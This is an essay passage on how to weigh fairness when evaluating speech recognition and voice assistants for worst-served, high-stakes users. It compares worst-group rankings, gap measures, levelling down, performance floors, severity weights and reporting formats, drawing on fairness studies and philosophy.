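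| Share of users included | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served 1% | 40% | 15% | 16% |
| Worst-served 10% | 7.6% | 5.55% | 16% |
| Worst-served 51% | 4.71% | 4.71% | 16% |
| Everyone | 4.36% | 4.605% | 16% |

B is better than A until the share reaches 51%, so the choice between them hardly depends on the exact percentage. C is worse than A once the share exceeds 3%, which is a good reason not to look only at the very worst-served users.

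Another advantage is that the evaluator does not have to name any groups. If half of the high-stakes users had a failure rate of 5% and the other half had 75%, the rule would pick out the second half even if no record distinguished them. The rule does require an estimate of each person's failure rate, and one request per person is not enough. After a single request, thousands of people have an observed failure rate of 100% under either system, and the evaluator cannot tell an occasional failure from a constant one.

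The ranking also leaves out severity. A paralysed man whose assistant fails 5% of the time would come far down the list, below people whose assistants fail more often but who only have to repeat a song title. To move him up, the evaluator would have to multiply each person's failure rate by a severity weight before ranking, and so would still have to choose the weights.

### When equality makes everyone worse off

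A company might instead try to close the gap between groups. The gap is 36 percentage points for A, 10.5 for B and zero for C. Someone who looked only at the gap would choose C, although it fails both groups more often than B does.

The model with the most equal error rates can still be a worse choice for the worst-served group. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognition models on Fair-Speech, and all nine made the most errors for Black speakers. It measured unfairness as the worst-served ethnic group's error rate divided by the best-served group's. Wav2Vec2, an older model, had the lowest ratio, at 1.58, but got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. Qwen3-ASR had a ratio of 3.03, because it got 8.5% wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. A Black customer would be far better off with Qwen3-ASR. The problems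 with Fair-Speech make the exact ratios uncertain, but they could hardly account for the difference between 41.6% and 8.5%.

Ginjala and colleagues also silenced 30% of each recording. The ratio fell for every model because the missing audio pushed all the groups towards high error rates. The models therefore scored as fairer on this measure even though their recognition had become less accurate.

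Whether a gap between groups grows or shrinks can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the pruning study, the error rate rose from 13.7% to 26.5% for Asian speakers and from 20.0% to 33.9% for Hispanic speakers as the researchers pruned more of one model. The difference between these groups grew from 6.3 to 7.4 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.28. The researchers therefore report both measures, along with the worst group's error rate.

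Philosophers use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making better-off people worse off without helping anyone. Parfit uses it as an objection to the belief that inequality is bad in itself. Anyone who believes this must accept that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even if it did nothing for blind people. The Priority View avoids this objection because it is based on how badly off people are, not on how they compare with others. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

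Most egalitarians also value well-being, so they can reply that levelling down is worse overall. Parfit (2012) thinks this doesn't answer the objection, which is that it is implausible that levelling down would be better in any respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin accepts that it would be better in one respect and rejects the assumption behind the objection, that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody. The dispute is still open, but an evaluator doesn't have to settle it, because both sides can agree that the city should not buy C when B is available.

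Mittelstadt and colleagues show how machine learning can produce levelling down without anyone intending it. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers could lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which would catch more cancers but also cause some false alarms. If they instead use their software to find the most accurate model that detects the same share of cancers in both groups, that model will usually flag fewer white patients as well as more Black patients. This is because the way to equalise the shares with the least loss of accuracy is to change the predictions the model is least sure about in both groups. Some white patients then lose a warning, and no Black patient gains from it. They also cite a review of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by detecting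 fewer cases, on average, in every group.

They do allow that levelling down can be used as temporary pressure. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, the city could refuse to launch A for anybody until it worked for high-stakes users, so the vendor would have to improve it to reach the 99,000 ordinary users. Those users would have no assistant in the meantime, so this is only worth doing if the vendor is likely to respond.

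High-stakes users gain when the city chooses B over A, so the choice is not levelling down. But the city should still ask whether ordinary users have to lose. If it could offer A to most residents and B to those who need it, the failure rate would be 4% for ordinary users and 15% for high-stakes users. The average would fall to 4.11%, lower than with either system alone. The city would have to pay for two contracts, and high-stakes users would have to identify themselves, but neither group would lose accuracy to benefit the other.

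### Floors

A floor sets a limit that the average cannot override:

a system passes if every group's failure rate is at or below the limit

Setting a floor, or a minimum level of performance for every group, fits sufficientarianism, the philosophical view that what matters most is for everyone to have enough. Accessibility audits take a similar approach when they fail a page for a single unmet criterion. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend floors for machine learning, which they call "minimum rate constraints". Developers have no reason to level down under a floor, because making a group worse off does not help them meet it.

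One experiment compared requiring equal rates with setting a minimum rate, using a census dataset common in fairness research. An ordinary model gave women favourable predictions much less often than men. Requiring equal rates raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. Setting a minimum rate raised the women's rate to the same level without changing the men's rate or accuracy. Raising the women's rate to the men's original level was also possible, but reduced accuracy more.

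The experiment makes floors look easier to meet than they often are. A developer can change how many favourable predictions a program gives by moving a threshold, but that won't make a speech recogniser recognise severely dysarthric speech. With a 10% limit, the city would have to reject both A and B. If it then bought nothing, the high-stakes users would go without an assistant that works for them 85% of the time. It would be better to require a fallback when a system fails to meet the floor. The city could then buy B and give those users another way to reach a person, such as an emergency button they can operate, while the failure rate stays above 10%.

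A floor also cannot rank products that all pass or all fail. B is better than A here, but both fail. A vendor at 11% has a strong reason to reach 10% and little reason to go further, while a vendor at 40% may give up. A floor therefore works best with another rule that compares the products.

The city would also need a stricter limit on failures for emergency calls than for the rest of the service. If 10% of calls failed, a person who calls a carer every night would be unable to get through about three times a month.

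### When one group's gain is another's loss

A change that helps some high-stakes users can hurt others. Ginjala and colleagues compared three sizes of Whisper and found that the largest had the smallest ratio of error rates between ethnic groups, 3.13 compared with 4.04 for the smallest version. But the ratio between accents was 5.34 for the largest version and 3.23 for the smallest, largely because the largest often added words that speakers with Indian accents hadn't said. Its error rate on those speakers was 19.0%, compared with 13.2% for the medium version. A single severity weight for "disadvantaged speakers" could not have revealed this trade-off.

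Disabled users' needs can conflict in the same way. Suppose 300 of the city's high-stakes users have aphasia and need the assistant to wait through long pauses. The other 700 give dozens of short commands a day, and a long wait after each one makes the assistant exhausting to use. Adding up harm might favour the 700, while the worst-group rule would favour whichever group currently fares worse. A setting that each user could change would serve both, and the evaluator should look for such a solution before weighing one group against the other. The test then has to include whether users can find and change the setting, because a control that people with aphasia cannot understand would not help them.

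### Who chooses the weights

Vendors know their products well but have an interest in the outcome. The seller of A would prefer a weight below 1.98, and the seller of B one above it. Independent benchmark makers have less at stake, but their choices may be just as hard to justify. AIMAC, for example, starts a critical web fault at 5 points and a serious one at 2. Whoever sets the weight should do so before seeing the results.

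High-stakes users know best what a failure costs them. The city could ask them, for example, how many short delays would be as bad as one missed call for help. Their answers will differ, and Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise fairness research for tending to assume that everyone values the same harm equally. The city can compare the whole range of answers with the break-even weight. If they run from 5 to 500, B is the better choice on every answer. If they run from 1 to 5, the choice is close and the city should say so. Ordinary users also have a claim to be heard, since they would bear the extra 495 failures.

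Regulators can apply the same rules to everyone and answer to the public for them, so they are well placed to set minimum standards for familiar dangers, such as failed emergency calls. Severity weights are harder for them to set because the harm from a failure varies so much with how the system is used. The Canadian standard gives disabled people priority in risk assessments but doesn't specify how much priority.

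Another possibility is to let each reader of a ranking choose the weights. After finding that programming dominated LMArena's votes, Jung and colleagues built an interface in which people can select topics, give some of them more weight and see how the chatbots' ranking changes. The changes can be large. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

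Ten people with experience of building or evaluating AI used the interface to choose one of ten models for a particular job. They paid attention to sample sizes, and one ignored a model that had won every comparison in a category because there were so few comparisons. Another discounted poor results on comparing decimal numbers, reasoning that students could do that themselves. Several opened individual prompts to check that a category contained what they needed, and some found that a broad category included topics irrelevant to them.

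Letting people choose their own weights is a good way to pick a chatbot for their own work, but it is less suited to protecting others. All ten participants were professionals or students acting as buyers, and a buyer can give high-stakes users a weight of zero. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. New weights also cannot correct errors in the underlying data. When exactly one of two answers to a maths question was right, visitors to LMArena voted for it only 74% of the time, so giving maths more weight would also give more weight to the voters' mistakes. The interface sorts prompts by topic, not by who wrote them, so nobody can use it to give more weight to blind users.

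### Publishing weights without inviting gaming

Mittelstadt and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If the city announced a weight of 10 for high-stakes failures, vendors would try to reduce the number that count as high-stakes, both by improving their products and by getting failures reclassified. Suppose A fails 5% of the time for half of its high-stakes users and 75% of the time for the other half, for an average of 40%. If the vendor persuaded the city to class 250 people from the second half as outside the product's intended use, the group's failure rate would fall to 28% without any change to the software.

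Keeping the weights secret would prevent some of this, but it would also stop residents from challenging them. For accessibility audits, W3C requires an auditor who provides a score to document how it works and give that explanation to the client. It is better to publish the weights and group definitions in advance but hide the test cases, as the organisers of the dysarthria competition did with their recordings. The evaluator should also count everyone in the original group, including people the vendor would prefer to exclude and those who have stopped using the product.

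### One weighted number or a table with floors

A single weighted score is convenient for ranking dozens of products, and it can show whether one product is improving over time. But very different products can have the same score. With a weight of 10, B has 5.96 points of harm per 100 users. A system D that failed 1% of ordinary users and 49.65% of high-stakes users would have the same score, so a city that saw only the score could not tell the two systems apart.

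A table of each group's results avoids this. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes reporting each group's results without combining them as the most common practice in research on fairness in speech technology. Patel and colleagues advise against overemphasizing averages and recommend reporting how much the results vary. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to publishing only the gap between groups, because readers then cannot see who is harmed or whether anyone has benefited. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate together with a measure of the gap.

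The table becomes hard to read with 20 groups, and a vendor can advertise whichever row looks best. The buyer still has to make the decision, and one in a hurry may look only at the largest group. Floors help because they draw attention to the rows that matter most. Ontario's approval of inaccurate AI scribes shows what can happen without floors.

For the city, a useful report would list the failure rates for both groups, how many people the evaluator tested in each, and the limit set for each group's rate. Anyone could then calculate the average, the worst-group score, or the expected harm with their own weight. The report could add that both systems exceed the limit for high-stakes users, and that B does less harm overall if a failure is at least twice as bad for them as for an ordinary user. Residents who disagreed with the purchase would know which judgement to dispute.
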